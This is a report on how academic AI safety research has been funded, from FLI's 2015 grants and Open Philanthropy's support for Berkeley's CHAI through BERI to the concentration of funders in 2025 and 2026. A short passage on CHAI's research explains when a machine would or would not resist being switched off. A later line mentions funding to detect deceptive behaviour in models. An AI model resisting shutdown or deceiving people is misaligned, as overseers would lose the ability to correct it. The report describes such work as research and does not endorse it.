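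Paul Christiano, a doctoral student at Berkeley, won $50,000 to study a compromise between two ways of controlling an AI system. Having a person approve every decision is safe but slow, while letting the system pursue a goal by itself is fast but dangerous if the goal is wrong. Christiano proposed that the system should do what a human supervisor would have told it to do if asked. He expected two problems: the system might predict the supervisor wrongly, and some tasks might be too complex for the supervisor to judge. He later left academia but continued to work on much the same subject. At OpenAI, he helped develop the method of training AI on human judgements that companies now use for chatbots, and he then founded a non-profit, the Alignment Research Center.

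Peter Asaro, at The New School in New York, received $116,974 for the policy project, to work out who should be liable when an autonomous system causes harm that its makers could not have predicted. The law can't punish the system, and it may seem unfair to blame a manufacturer for behaviour nobody could foresee. Asaro planned to analyse concepts such as intention and responsibility, survey the existing law and write a book-length study with recommendations. He presented a paper on the problem at an American AI symposium in 2016.

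These five are among the better-known winners and are probably not typical. Open Philanthropy reviewed the first-year reports of the eight or so projects that had been below the cut-off until it offered its money. It judged that six had gone fairly well and two had made less progress than expected.

### The Oxford–Cambridge centre

The largest award, $1.5 million, went to a joint centre of FHI and CSER and was the most that FLI expected to give any centre. The proposal, *Strategic Research Center for Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Future of Life Institute), promised policies that governments and companies could use to reduce the long-term risks of AI, especially those from systems that surpass people in most areas that matter. Bostrom and Ó hÉigeartaigh led the centre, which soon called itself the Strategic AI Research Centre.

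Oxford announced the $1.5 million award for the joint centre as £1 million, which is roughly correct at the July 2015 exchange rate (about £960,000). A larger figure of about $1.8 million is correct for all of FHI's awards together. According to the Oxford Martin School's *£1 million grant for research into long-term impacts of artificial intelligence*, FHI also had the awards to Evans ($227,212) and Owen Cotton-Barratt ($119,670), which bring the total to $1,846,882. FLI lists Cotton-Barratt under the Centre for Effective Altruism, a separate charity in Oxford. Some of the joint centre's money was for CSER, however, and neither university seems to have published the split.

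If FLI paid the $1.5 million in equal instalments, it came to about £320,000 a year for the two institutes together. FHI's second grant from the Martin School was worth about £400,000 a year to FHI alone. FLI's award was therefore no larger than the Martin School's funding, but it arrived the year after that funding ended. Oxford expected the award to make FHI the largest institute in the world working on smarter-than-human AI, and FHI was advertising for computer scientists and policy analysts on the day of the announcement.

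All the multi-year grants were due to end by August 2018. After that, the two institutes had to find other funding for anyone they had hired.

### Did the gift start the field in universities?

The list of winners is the best evidence that the gift made AI safety research more respectable among academics. Besides Dietterich, it included Manuela Veloso of Carnegie Mellon, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, and Francesca Rossi of the University of Padova, the president of the main international conference on AI. Rossi said the programme filled a gap in research funding, according to *New International Grants Program Jump-Starts Research to Ensure AI Remains Beneficial* (Kumar, 2015). A student who wanted to work on AI safety in 2014 would have had difficulty finding a supervisor in most computer science departments, but after July 2015 could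 point to well-known professors who had accepted money for it.

The programme may also have encouraged other funders. Open Philanthropy reports that the National Science Foundation, the American government's main funder of computer science, included similar language in a call for proposals after Russell argued for it. An official had approached him partly because of the open letter. In a news release published by the Future of Life Institute, the founders of the Leverhulme Centre at Cambridge described it as building on the "Puerto Rico Agenda". However, both examples suggest the influence of the letter and the conference, which came before Musk's pledge and didn't depend on it. Open Philanthropy also thought the competition might be connected to an American military research programme on AI that can explain its decisions, but it had no specific evidence.

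By early 2017 the winners had produced 43 peer-reviewed papers and organised or taken part in 87 workshops. The papers are limited evidence that the gift paid for new safety research, because professors with a new grant will publish something and may describe work they had already planned as safety research. FLI promised to reject applicants who relabelled an existing programme. In 2017 Open Philanthropy said it had become more worried about relabelling since making its grant, although it didn't name any project.

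Open Philanthropy's assessment of the awards gives a rough idea of how many depended on the programme. It considered four especially likely to help the field grow. It found nine others promising enough that it might have funded them itself, and thought they probably wouldn't have happened otherwise. Eight more went to people or organisations in effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with its money and time. These recipients might well have pursued similar projects anyway, as might those behind at least some of the six policy and strategy projects. Even if all 13 awards in the first two groups depended on the programme, they made up only about a third of the 37. Open Philanthropy had little confidence in these judgements because it had not studied the projects in depth. It also wasn't neutral, since it had paid for part of the programme and had since hired Dewey.

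A fair test of the programme would compare winners who scored just above the cut-off with applicants who scored just below it, since the two groups were probably about equally good. A researcher could count how much safety research each group published over the next five years and how many students they trained in it. FLI and Open Philanthropy would have to release the losing finalists' names and scores to someone who could keep them confidential. The comparison would involve perhaps a few dozen people, so only a large effect would be visible. It would also understate the programme's effect if the losing applicants were influenced by the news that famous professors and Musk were taking AI safety seriously.

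Measuring the effect of the publicity would require knowing how many computer scientists would have taken up the subject without it. Interest would probably have grown anyway, because Bostrom's *Superintelligence* had come out in 2014 and AI was improving quickly.

On this evidence, academic AI safety research began before Musk's gift. Oxford had employed people to study existential risk for ten years, and FHI had hired technical AI safety researchers by 2012. The gift probably brought the subject into ordinary computer science departments sooner than they would have taken it up themselves. But a grant of $60,000 a year can't keep a research group going, so the researchers who wanted to continue after 2018 needed other funders.

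### FLI after the first round

FLI kept Musk's other $4 million for whichever areas proved most promising. In 2016 Open Philanthropy recommended another $100,000 to FLI, mainly to help it run a new call for technical proposals. FLI's second round, in 2018, gave about $2 million to ten projects, less than a third of the first round's total. Musk had meanwhile helped found OpenAI, though he later broke with it.

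In 2021, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave FLI coins of another cryptocurrency, Shiba Inu. They were worth about $665 million on paper when FLI received them, more than 66 times what Musk had pledged. The paper value is an unreliable guide to what FLI could spend, because selling so many coins at once drives the price down.

FLI named its doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships after Buterin. Under the terms FLI offered before pausing applications in 2026, a five-year doctoral fellowship at an American university costs at least $210,000 before tuition. That is larger than 30 of the 37 individual awards made in 2015. The fellowship also supports one student throughout a doctorate, whereas a 2015 winner had to pass a review every year. FLI's five-year grant for CSER's director also provided long-term support.

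A student on one of these fellowships has more security than most of the 2015 winners had, but the funding is just as dependent on a single donor. The money universities received from FLI came mainly from Musk's fortune in 2015 and has probably come mainly from Buterin's since 2021. Unless FLI's other income grew enormously after 2021, Buterin's gift probably accounts for most of what it has ever received.

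## How did Open Philanthropy build centres and laboratories in universities?

Open Philanthropy has funded AI safety research in universities, from whole centres to a single student's doctorate. It made large grants to FHI at Oxford and to Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley. CHAI is the more useful case here because Open Philanthropy funded its launch, published its reasons for doing so and recorded a forecast of how well the centre would do.

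### The founding grant

In August 2016, Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $5,555,550 over five years, or about $1.1 million a year. Russell led the centre with seven other professors at Berkeley, Cornell University and the University of Michigan. They planned to study how a machine could learn human values from evidence such as text and video, and how it should handle a goal that includes a term like "health", which nobody can define completely.

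*UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible AI (2016)* explains why Open Philanthropy funded a whole centre rather than a few research projects. A centre would give curious researchers somewhere to learn about AI safety and perhaps make a career of it. It would also let people already in the field spend more time on it, and a well-funded group at a leading university would help make the subject a normal part of machine learning. Open Philanthropy's staff were also studying how earlier philanthropists had built academic fields, and had the impression that successful efforts very often included new centres. This is weak evidence that centres work, because unsuccessful efforts may have included them just as often.

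Open Philanthropy also made the grant because of Russell himself. He had co-written one of the most widely used AI textbooks, and it knew of no mainstream academic of similar seniority who was more focused on the risks of advanced AI. A less famous professor might have done equally good research but would have found it harder to persuade other computer scientists to take the subject seriously.

Russell estimated that the centre could spend $1.5 million to $2 million in its first year and eventually about $7 million a year. The grant would cover 56% to 74% of the first year's budget, but only 16% of the eventual one. He already had about $340,000 from FLI, $280,000 from the American military's research agency DARPA, and $1.5 million over ten years from the Leverhulme Trust. Most of this money was already allocated, and he did not intend to announce a centre without substantial new funding.

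Russell had also applied to the National Science Foundation for roughly $7 million to $10 million over ten years. Open Philanthropy decided not to wait for the result of this very competitive process, which was at least several months away. It knew of no other funder that might soon give the centre a large sum. The application seems to have failed, since CHAI's later reports describe gifts as its main support. Without Open Philanthropy, CHAI would probably not have opened in 2016.

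### Did the forecast come true?

The write-up has no list of reservations. Berkeley's staff reviewed it before publication, which may have discouraged frank criticism. The clearest sign of doubt is the forecast, which gave a 50% chance that two years later CHAI would both be spending at least $2 million a year and have a reputation in the field that at least one of Open Philanthropy's technical advisers considered reasonably good.

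The forecast was almost certainly wrong about spending. CHAI spent about $1.45 million in 2018 and did not reach $2 million until 2019. BERI, the charity that hires staff and buys equipment for university groups, also helped CHAI. But even if BERI had spent all of Open Philanthropy's first grant for that work in 2018, the total would have been $1.85 million. CHAI could have passed the threshold only if BERI had also spent a good deal of another donor's money on it that year.

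CHAI very likely met the condition on reputation, because its members were publishing at the main machine-learning conferences. Open Philanthropy doesn't seem to have published an adviser's verdict, though. CHAI missed a target by about a year, but that target had a 50% chance of being met, so missing it isn't evidence of bad judgement.

CHAI also spent less than it planned in later years. It expected a budget of about $3 million for 2019 and spent two-thirds of that. In 2020 it spent $1.65 million of a planned $2.15 million, mainly because of the pandemic. At the end of 2019 it had enough money to operate for over two more years, though donors who saw a budget of $7 million a year in 2016 could easily have concluded that it was short of money. It may instead have lacked suitable people, or ways to hire them quickly.

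### What CHAI produced

CHAI's research starts from a criticism of how engineers usually build AI systems. They give the system a fixed objective, and the system pursues it even if they have left out something important. For example, a social media company that sets an algorithm to maximise the time people spend on its site may get one that promotes extreme material. In *CHAI Progress Report*, Russell (2022) proposed a different design, in which the machine aims to give people what they prefer but is uncertain what that is, and learns about it from what they do.

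The researchers study this as an "assistance game", a mathematical model in which a machine pursues a person's goal but only the person knows what that goal is. If the person reaches for the off switch when the machine is about to act, the machine can treat this as evidence that the action would be bad. If it rates the person's judgement as reliable enough, it expects a better result from being switched off than from continuing, so it doesn't resist. A machine that was certain of its objective would have no such reason to stop. CHAI's proofs hold only under particular conditions, and the problem is much harder when people behave irrationally or disagree with one another.

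Companies have not built today's chatbots this way. Russell (2023), in *Progress Report*, acknowledged that large language models work according to unknown principles, which makes it hard to prove anything about them. CHAI has also looked for weaknesses in existing systems. Its researchers found a simple strategy that beats superhuman Go programs but would not fool a human player.

By April 2022 CHAI had 9 faculty investigators, 18 affiliated academics, about 30 graduate students and postdocs, and a staff of 5. It reported 54 papers for the 18 months to the end of 2021, and another 32 by its student researchers in the year to April 2023. These counts are a poor measure of what the grants bought, because CHAI's publication lists include work by affiliates at other universities and some research only loosely connected with safety, such as a general test of language models' knowledge, which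 AI companies later used to advertise their products' capabilities.

The careers of CHAI's students are better evidence, since one aim of the founding grant was to bring people into the field. In their first report, Russell and his staff named six people who had recently finished at CHAI, and in the second they named four more. Six of the ten stayed in universities, three of them as professors at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), Carnegie Mellon and Oregon State. Two joined DeepMind, one went to a self-driving car company, and Adam Gleave went to FAR.ai, a new organisation for AI safety research. The three new professors can train their own students, which may matter more in the long run than the papers.

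Some of the ten would have had similar careers without CHAI, because Berkeley's computer science department already attracted very good students and Russell was supervising some of them. Nobody seems to have compared CHAI's graduates with those of similar Berkeley laboratories. But outside opinion of the centre was favourable. Its work on technical AI safety was the second most cited of any organisation's between 2016 and 2020. Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on their giving, recommended the centre to donors, and its *Center for Human-Compatible AI* describes training future researchers as part of the centre's work.

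CHAI also organised an annual workshop, which had over 150 participants in 2021 and over 200 in 2023. It held its first workshop with government funding in October 2022, six years after it was founded, when the National Science Foundation paid for 51 people to meet in Berkeley and draw up a research agenda. Open Philanthropy had hoped to make AI safety a normal academic subject, but normal academic funding was slow to follow, at least at CHAI.

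### The renewal

The table lists the published grants that Open Philanthropy recommended for CHAI. Some went to Berkeley and others to BERI.

| Date | Recipient | Amount | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | Berkeley | $5,555,550 | Launching CHAI |
| July 2017 | BERI | $403,890 | Contractors and part-time staff |
| January 2019 | BERI | $250,000 | Machine-learning engineers |
| 2019 | Berkeley | $200,000 | Graduate students and postdocs |
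| November 2019 | BERI | $705,000 | Engineers and other support |
| January 2021 | Berkeley | $11,955,246 | More research and student training |
| February 2022 | BERI | $1,126,160 | A computing cluster |
| After February 2022 | BERI | $1,050,000 | Interns |

These grants total $21.2 million, a sixth of which went through BERI. The table leaves out $17,000 that Open Philanthropy recommended for a publicity firm to promote Russell's book *Human Compatible*. The book was partly an introduction to CHAI's ideas, so the money helped the centre as well as its director.

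Open Philanthropy's 2019 grant to Berkeley was small and spread over two years. Its January 2021 renewal gave CHAI $2.4 million a year for five years, a total more than twice the founding grant. The renewal came about seven months before the founding grant was due to end, so CHAI did not have to warn students or staff that their funding might stop. Open Philanthropy had already concluded from FLI's competition that long commitments made hiring easier, and the renewal gave CHAI a second one in a row.

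Open Philanthropy changed the amount of the renewal in April 2024 without publishing the reason. It probably added about $600,000. EA Forum's *Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence* lists just over $17.1 million from Open Philanthropy to CHAI up to June 2022, whereas the three grants to Berkeley now total $17.7 million.

The five years ended around January 2026. Open Philanthropy, by then called Coefficient Giving, doesn't appear to have announced a third grant of this kind. It may have extended the second grant, or made a third that it hasn't yet published.

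CHAI may also have had money left. It had about $3.9 million in cash and pledges at the end of 2020, and the renewal brought that to $15.8 million. This would have lasted until early 2028 if CHAI had kept spending $2.2 million a year, as it planned to in 2021, or until spring 2026 at $3 million a year. CHAI took on more students and postdocs after 2020, so 2028 is probably too optimistic unless other donors gave substantial amounts.

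The foundation has continued to support individual laboratories at Berkeley. In February 2025 it recommended $775,000 for the InterACT Laboratory, according to Longterm Wiki's *UC Berkeley — InterACT Lab*. Anca Dragan, one of CHAI's founding professors, leads the laboratory, which studies how AI systems can work with and around people. Part of CHAI's founding group therefore still had the foundation's support, but a gift to one professor's laboratory doesn't pay for a centre's administrators or annual workshop.

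If CHAI's money ran out, its professors would keep their jobs, because they hold posts in ordinary university departments. Its postdocs, engineers and administrators would be at greater risk of losing theirs.

### How much of CHAI's income came from Open Philanthropy?

CHAI has not published a full list of its donors, so Open Philanthropy's share of its funding can only be estimated. According to the EA Forum, by June 2022 CHAI had also received almost $780,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and just over $120,000 from Effective Altruism Funds, which pools donations. If CHAI had no other funders, Open Philanthropy's $17.1 million would be 95% of its funding, and the effective number of funders would be 1.1.

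That share is too high, because the list omits Russell's earlier grants and all gifts from individuals. CHAI's own finances give a better estimate, since any money it had received or been promised by the end of 2020 must have been either spent or still in reserve. CHAI spent $5.1 million from 2018 to 2020 and had $3.9 million left, a total of $9.0 million. By then Open Philanthropy had committed $5.76 million to Berkeley for the centre, or 64% of that total. Its true share was lower, because the total leaves out what CHAI spent in 2016 and 2017.

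Adding the renewal to both amounts raises Open Philanthropy's share to 85%, or $17.7 million out of $20.9 million. Gifts from other donors since 2021 would reduce that share, while counting the grants through BERI would raise it to between 87% and 92%, depending on how much of BERI's help CHAI had already included in its own spending.

Open Philanthropy therefore probably provided between 80% and 90% of all funding committed to CHAI since 2016. At 85%, the effective number of funders can't be more than 1.4. CHAI's income was more varied in its first years than its history suggests, and it became more dependent on Open Philanthropy when the foundation increased its support. The grant that gave CHAI five years of financial security also made its main funder harder to replace.

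Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation, also lists the renewal on its website. The couple very likely provided nearly all of the money Open Philanthropy gave to CHAI.

### Why some of the money went through BERI

Andrew Critch, a researcher at CHAI, founded BERI in 2017. Open Philanthropy's first grant to BERI, that July, paid for its core staff and for help with things like websites and events. Later grants covered jobs closer to the research.

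In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $250,000 for BERI to hire temporary or permanent machine-learning engineers for CHAI. Its staff had concluded from conversations with professors and students that the centre would make more progress with engineering help. Doctoral students can write code for experiments, but this takes time from their research and they eventually graduate, whereas an engineer can maintain the same tools for several projects at once. In November 2019 Open Philanthropy added $705,000, which included another year of support for the engineers and two years of general support for CHAI.

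Engineers were hard to keep. Russell reported in 2022 that one of CHAI's research engineers had left for a master's degree in Zurich and another for Google. BERI could speed up hiring, but it could not match the salaries or job security of a large technology company.

The cluster, a set of linked computers for large experiments, was the most expensive item. In February 2022, Open Philanthropy recommended $1,126,160 for BERI to help set up the cluster, buy computing resources and hire a part-time administrator. Another grant paid for interns' stipends, software and computing. Open Philanthropy first stated the amount as $500,000 over two years, but according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — CHAI Internships*, it had risen to $1,050,000 by May 2025.

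Universities can buy computers too. Open Philanthropy recommended $2,587,634 over three years directly to Berkeley to pay for computing in the laboratory of another of its professors, Jacob Steinhardt. The case for using BERI is therefore mostly about speed and convenience. BERI says its services are difficult or impossible to get through normal university channels, but it has an obvious interest in saying so. Still, Open Philanthropy kept using BERI for years after the first grant, and presumably would have stopped if CHAI had found it no quicker than Berkeley.

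By July 2022, BERI had received over $7 million from Tallinn, over $1.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and over $3.3 million from Open Philanthropy, according to EA Forum's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative*. Tallinn's money could pay for BERI's managers and for help to CHAI without appearing in the centre's accounts, which is another reason the estimates of Open Philanthropy's share are uncertain.

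Open Philanthropy has also used BERI to support smaller groups. It recommended $30,000 over three years for BERI to help Dylan Hadfield-Menell, the CHAI graduate who became a professor at MIT, and $59,400 for BERI to help Dragan's laboratory. In October 2023 it gave BERI another $70,000 to accept more groups into its university programme the following year, according to Longterm Wiki's *Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative — University Collaboration Program*. Hadfield-Menell's $10,000 a year could cover software, travel and occasional expert help that a new professor might otherwise have to arrange alone, but it would not pay for a student.

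A group that relies on BERI depends on a very small organisation. In April 2026 BERI advertised for a deputy director who would eventually take over as its head. The job combined accounting, legal work, hiring, grant management and support for research groups abroad, which BERI said would be five or six separate roles in a larger organisation. If the person doing all of this leaves, several universities may simultaneously have trouble paying contractors.

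### Professors, doctoral students and an open call

A grant to one professor is quicker to set up than a centre and commits the funder to much less. In December 2025 Coefficient Giving awarded $412,500 over two years to a team led by Pascal Poupart of the University of Waterloo and Sriram Ganapathi of Carleton University, both in Canada. According to the University of Waterloo's *Professors Pascal Poupart and Sriram Ganapathi awarded Coefficient Giving grant* (2025), they will try to make AI agents, systems that carry out tasks by themselves, safer and more reliable. That is about $206,000 a year, more than three times the roughly $60,000 that many of FLI's winners had in 2015. The grant has to support work at two universities but should be enough to employ several students.

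Computing has made some laboratories far more expensive. Steinhardt's grant provides about $863,000 a year for computing alone. In 2016 Open Philanthropy launched CHAI, a centre with eight professors at three universities, for about $1.1 million a year in total. A donor starting a centre today would need a much bigger budget than CHAI's to fund experiments on large models, or would have to choose research that needs little computing.

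Open Philanthropy has also funded doctoral students directly. Its first class of AI fellows, in 2018, had seven students. A fellowship makes it easier for a professor to supervise work on AI safety, because the professor doesn't have to fund the student's salary. The student is also less affected if the professor's grant ends. CHAI's students could also get fellowships from funders outside the field. Alyssa Li Dayan, one of Russell's students, won one from the Hertz Foundation, which supports doctoral students across the sciences.

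In 2025 Open Philanthropy announced about $40 million for a request for proposals in technical AI safety, open to universities and other recipients. That is more than twice its total grants to Berkeley for CHAI since 2016. The Canadian award to Poupart and Ganapathi may have come from this request, but the timing alone doesn't prove it.

An open call reaches people whom a funder would not find through its existing contacts. Open Philanthropy's staff chose Russell in 2016 after discussing support for his work with him several times, and they already knew his proposal from FLI's competition. A professor in Waterloo with no such connection could answer a public request. The funder's staff still decide which research directions to invite and which proposals to fund.

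It is too early to evaluate the projects that began in 2025. A two-year award made that December will run until late 2027, and its students may not finish their doctorates for several years after that.

The call did not make the field less dependent on Moskovitz and Tuna. Berger (2025), in *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025*, described Good Ventures as Open Philanthropy's main funder and said it was approaching its founders' intended level of spending. Unless other donors contributed to the $40 million, laboratories at dozens of universities could each win a separate grant and still rely on the same couple.

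## Who pays for academic AI safety research now, and how concentrated is the money?

Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building (mainly training and recruiting people) in 2024, and $351 million in 2025. By September 2026 it was on course to commit over $1 billion for the year, according to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). In August alone it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. Universities receive only part of this money, and their share is probably shrinking.

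The best overview of the other private funders is Manifund's *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), last updated on 1 November. Manifund is on its own list because it runs a website where donors fund publicly posted projects. The figures cover AI safety work both inside and outside universities, and the 2026 shares don't add up to exactly 100% because of rounding.

| Funder | 2025 | Share | 2026, expected | Share |
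|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | $409 million | 72% | $1,000 million | 54% |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 0% | $250 million | 13% |
| Longview Philanthropy | $60 million | 11% | $200 million | 11% |
| Macroscopic | $30 million | 5% | $100 million | 5% |
| Astralis Foundation | no figure | – | $100 million | 5% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | $35 million | 6% | $64 million | 3% |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 0% | $45 million | 2% |
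| Schmidt Sciences | $10 million | 2% | $20 million | 1% |
| Five smaller funders | $22 million | 4% | $73 million | 4% |
| Total | $566 million | | $1,852 million | |

### Which funders pay universities, and on what terms?

Coefficient Giving usually pays universities for a specific project. Three partial lists of its grants between July 2024 and June 2025 include 16 university grants with stated amounts, and the median is about $757,000. Six of the 16, accounting for 42% of the money, paid for benchmarks, which are standard tests of what an AI system can do. The largest of these was $3.39 million to Berkeley for a test of AI's ability to carry out cyberattacks. Stanford, Maryland and Princeton also received benchmark grants.

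Researchers can use a benchmark to show that a model has become dangerous, but a professor funded to build one can't move the money to a different question when the field changes. Independent non-profits on the same grant lists often received general support, which they can spend on any of their work. BlueDot Impact, which trains people for careers in AI safety, got $25.6 million in general support.

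Some university groups get larger sums for a whole programme. Open Philanthropy recommended $3.6 million for research at MIT on trends in AI and $5.4 million for Oxford's AI Governance Initiative. The Oxford grant was 17 times the $311,000 recommended in Tallinn's 2025 round for what appears to be the same group. If these were the group's only two sources of income, its effective number of funders would be 1.1.

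In November 2026, a professor with an idea for a technical project has few places to send it. Manifund lists open calls from Coefficient Giving for training programmes, events and new organisations, but none specifically for technical research at universities. Calls for training can still help a university group. An earlier one funded a summer research fellowship for students at the University of Chicago, according to Good Ventures' *University of Chicago — Existential Risk Laboratory Fellowship Program (2025)*. The two grants totalled $380,800, of which Chicago received $244,728 and BERI the rest.

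Schmidt Sciences gives far less but concentrates on academics. In 2025 it announced more than $10 million for 27 AI safety projects, an average of about $370,000. Ohio State University's *Event Recap* lists two Schmidt awards, $500,000 to three researchers for AI safety and $92,364 to another for work on the safety of language models while they are in use. A 2026 call for proposals on interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, offered $300,000 to $1 million for ways to detect and correct deceptive behaviour.

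All three of Schmidt's 2026 safety calls have closed. It had planned to decide on two of them in the summer, but by 1 November it had announced no winners and had no new safety call open. The head of its AI safety programme left for the OpenAI Foundation in July, and its website lists no successor. A delay of a few months matters to professors who have to offer doctoral places at a fixed time of year.

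The Survival and Flourishing Fund accepts applications from anyone, but little of its money goes directly to universities. In 2025 it recommended $582,000 for Oxford, Cornell and Toronto, or 1.7% of the round. Including two more university-linked groups funded through BERI raises the share to 4.2%. The AI Futures Project, a non-profit that forecasts AI development, got $2.0 million, about 3.5 times as much as the three universities together.

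Some of the fund's money also depends on the recipient raising more from other donors by a deadline. The Toronto group's $51,000 pledge, for example, matched donations dollar for dollar until 30 September 2026. Other recipients chose less generous rates, the lowest of which requires an organisation to raise $4 for every $1 from Tallinn. The Survival and Flourishing Fund hopes that these pledges will bring in other donors and make recipients less dependent on its own process. They might, but a university group without a fundraiser will find it harder to meet the condition than a non-profit whose director spends much of the year talking to donors.

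Longview, Macroscopic and Astralis mostly find recipients themselves, so a researcher their staff have never met is unlikely to get a grant. Longview, founded in London in 2018, advises wealthy people on their giving and also runs its own funds. Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, is interested in the misuse of AI, cooperation between AI systems and the welfare of those systems. It makes grants of $100,000 to $15 million and doesn't answer most proposals. Astralis pools money from more than a dozen donors and works mainly on Europe and Asia. Manifund doesn't break down the three funders' giving by type of recipient, so universities may receive much of it or almost none.

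The OpenAI Foundation, a non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, is the hardest funder to assess. In June 2026 it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for what it calls AI resilience, which includes model safety, defences against biological and cyber attacks, and research on AI's effects on young people. By November it had not published the recipients, and researchers had no way to apply.

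### The concentration index for the whole field

For 2025 the concentration index is:

H = 0.72² + 0.11² + 0.06² + 0.05² + … ≈ 0.54

The effective number of funders in 2025 was therefore about 1.9. Coefficient Giving accounts for 0.52 of the index of 0.54, so the other funders hardly affect the result. Based on the figures expected for 2026, the index would fall to 0.33 and the effective number would rise to 3.0.

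The fall in concentration may not be real. The $250 million for the OpenAI Foundation is Manifund's estimate, and without that money the 2026 index would be 0.42 and the effective number 2.4. Longview's $200 million comes from recruitment material that Longview has since removed. Macroscopic's $100 million is a maximum for all its interests, including animal welfare. If the OpenAI Foundation paid nothing in 2026 and Longview and Macroscopic gave only what they gave in 2025, the index would be 0.53, almost the same as in 2025.

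Coefficient's figure is more reliable. Manifund describes the $1 billion as money for catastrophic risks in general, which would include pandemics, but Coefficient announced more than $1 billion for AI alone and reported biosecurity separately. For 2025, Manifund's figure of $409 million is higher than Coefficient's own $351 million because it includes a fund with a broader remit. Using Coefficient's figure lowers the 2025 index only to 0.50.

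Some money also appears twice in the list. Coefficient supports BlueDot, which makes its own grants, and the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund gives some of its money through Manifund. Lightcone Commons, a new regranting process in which part-time evaluators advise several donors, receives money from two funds that also make their own grants. Removing BlueDot, Manifund and Lightcone Commons would raise the 2026 index from 0.33 to 0.35. Manifund estimates that this double counting makes little difference to the totals, which is probably right.

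These sums are also commitments that often cover several years. A two-year grant of $70 million counts in full in the year it is announced, so the 2026 total is a poor guide to how much money researchers will have available in 2028.

### Several funders, the same donor

Until 2026 the Survival and Flourishing Fund was an alternative to Moskovitz and Tuna, because Tallinn funded its grants. In 2026 Moskovitz became a funder too. The fund recommended $63.13 million in its main round that year, and Tallinn is to provide $34.10 million of it and Moskovitz $29.03 million, or 46%. Tallinn's share is almost the same as the $34.33 million recommended in 2025, so nearly all the growth came from Moskovitz, who was already the largest donor in the field.

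Moskovitz also agreed to put about $5 million into the first round of Lightcone Commons, and Tallinn offered $10 million on condition that others matched it. If all of Coefficient's $1 billion comes from Moskovitz and Tuna, counting these amounts by donor raises the field's 2026 index from 0.33 to 0.35 and lowers the effective number from 3.0 to 2.9. The change is small because Coefficient was already dominant.

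This overlap in donors can matter much more to a single institute. Suppose a university group gets half its income from Coefficient and half from the Survival and Flourishing Fund. In 2025 it had two independent donors, so its effective number of donors was 2. If its 2026 grant from the fund came from Tallinn and Moskovitz in the same proportions as the whole round, Moskovitz and Tuna would provide 73% of the group's income, and the effective number would fall to about 1.7. If the whole grant came from Moskovitz, the effective number would be 1, even though the group would still have two funders.

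One funder in the table can also represent many donors. Astralis says that none of its donors dominates, and Longview advises several. Each funder's donors decide for themselves how much to give, but they rely on the same staff for advice on where to give it, so they could all stop funding a university at once if those staff lost confidence in it.

### What share do universities receive?

Nobody seems to publish a total for AI safety funding at universities, but partial lists of grants allow a rough estimate. The table's 2024 figures come from Good Ventures' *Showing grants tagged "Potential Risks from Advanced AI"*, and its June 2025 figures come from Good Ventures' *Grants Database*.

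| Grants | Total | To universities | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures, July–October 2024 | $11.1 million | $4.5 million | 40% |
| Open Philanthropy, around early 2025 | $27.9 million | $11.4 million | 41% |
| Good Ventures, June 2025, AI risk only | $29.2 million | $6.0 million | 21% |
| Good Ventures, June 2025, with field-building | $56.0 million | $6.0 million | 11% |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, 2025 | $34.3 million | $0.6 million | 2% |

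Open Philanthropy recommended the grants on both Good Ventures lists. Universities received 23% of its money across the three lists combined, including the field-building grants. If that share held for all of 2025, they received about $94 million of Coefficient's $409 million. Adding all of Schmidt's $10 million and the $0.6 million from the Survival and Flourishing Fund brings the total to about $105 million, or 19% of the field's private funding.

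That estimate could easily be wrong by half. Using the lowest share for Coefficient in the table gives universities about 10% of the field's money in 2025, and using the highest gives 31%. The calculation assumes that Longview, Macroscopic and the smaller funders gave universities nothing, which probably understates their contribution. It also assumes that Schmidt funded only universities, which overstates Schmidt's. Grants through BERI don't count as university money here, even when they pay for work in a university laboratory.

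Universities depend more on one funder than the field as a whole does. On the central estimate, Coefficient provided 90% of their private AI safety money in 2025, which gives a concentration index of 0.82 and an effective number of funders of 1.2. The low and high estimates give effective numbers of 1.5 and 1.1. Including FLI's fellowships and any grants from Longview or Macroscopic would slightly reduce the measured concentration. But most of the funders that make the field look more varied in 2026 have not shown that they fund universities.

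### Has the money moved to independent non-profits?

The universities' share of the Open Philanthropy grants on these lists fell from about 40% to 21% or less in under a year. This is weak evidence, because each list covers only a few months and one or two grants can change the share. In June 2025 two non-profits, OpenMined and the Center for a New American Security, together received $19.3 million, about two-thirds of the AI risk money on the list. Without those grants, the universities' share would have been 61%.

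The largest recent grants are for organisations that are not universities. In 2026 Coefficient approved $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation for research on making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend. It also recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, a non-profit laboratory, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which studies trends in AI. Redwood had already received $36 million in November 2025, according to Semafor's *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Kairos, which began by supporting student groups, has raised $50 million for two years.

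Universities helped train some of the people who now work outside them. One is Adam Gleave, a CHAI graduate who co-founded and runs FAR.AI. FAR.AI secured over $30 million in 2025 from funders including Coefficient, Schmidt and the Survival and Flourishing Fund, according to *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support*. That is more than the $21.2 million in published grants that Open Philanthropy recommended for CHAI from 2016 onwards.

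FLI's funding has also shifted away from universities. In 2015, universities and IDSIA received 89% of the money in its first competition. In 2025, it listed eight grants totalling $7.08 million. The three largest, totalling $5.25 million, went to organisations that are not universities, so universities received at most 26% of the money. This comparison probably leaves out FLI's doctoral and postdoctoral fellowships.

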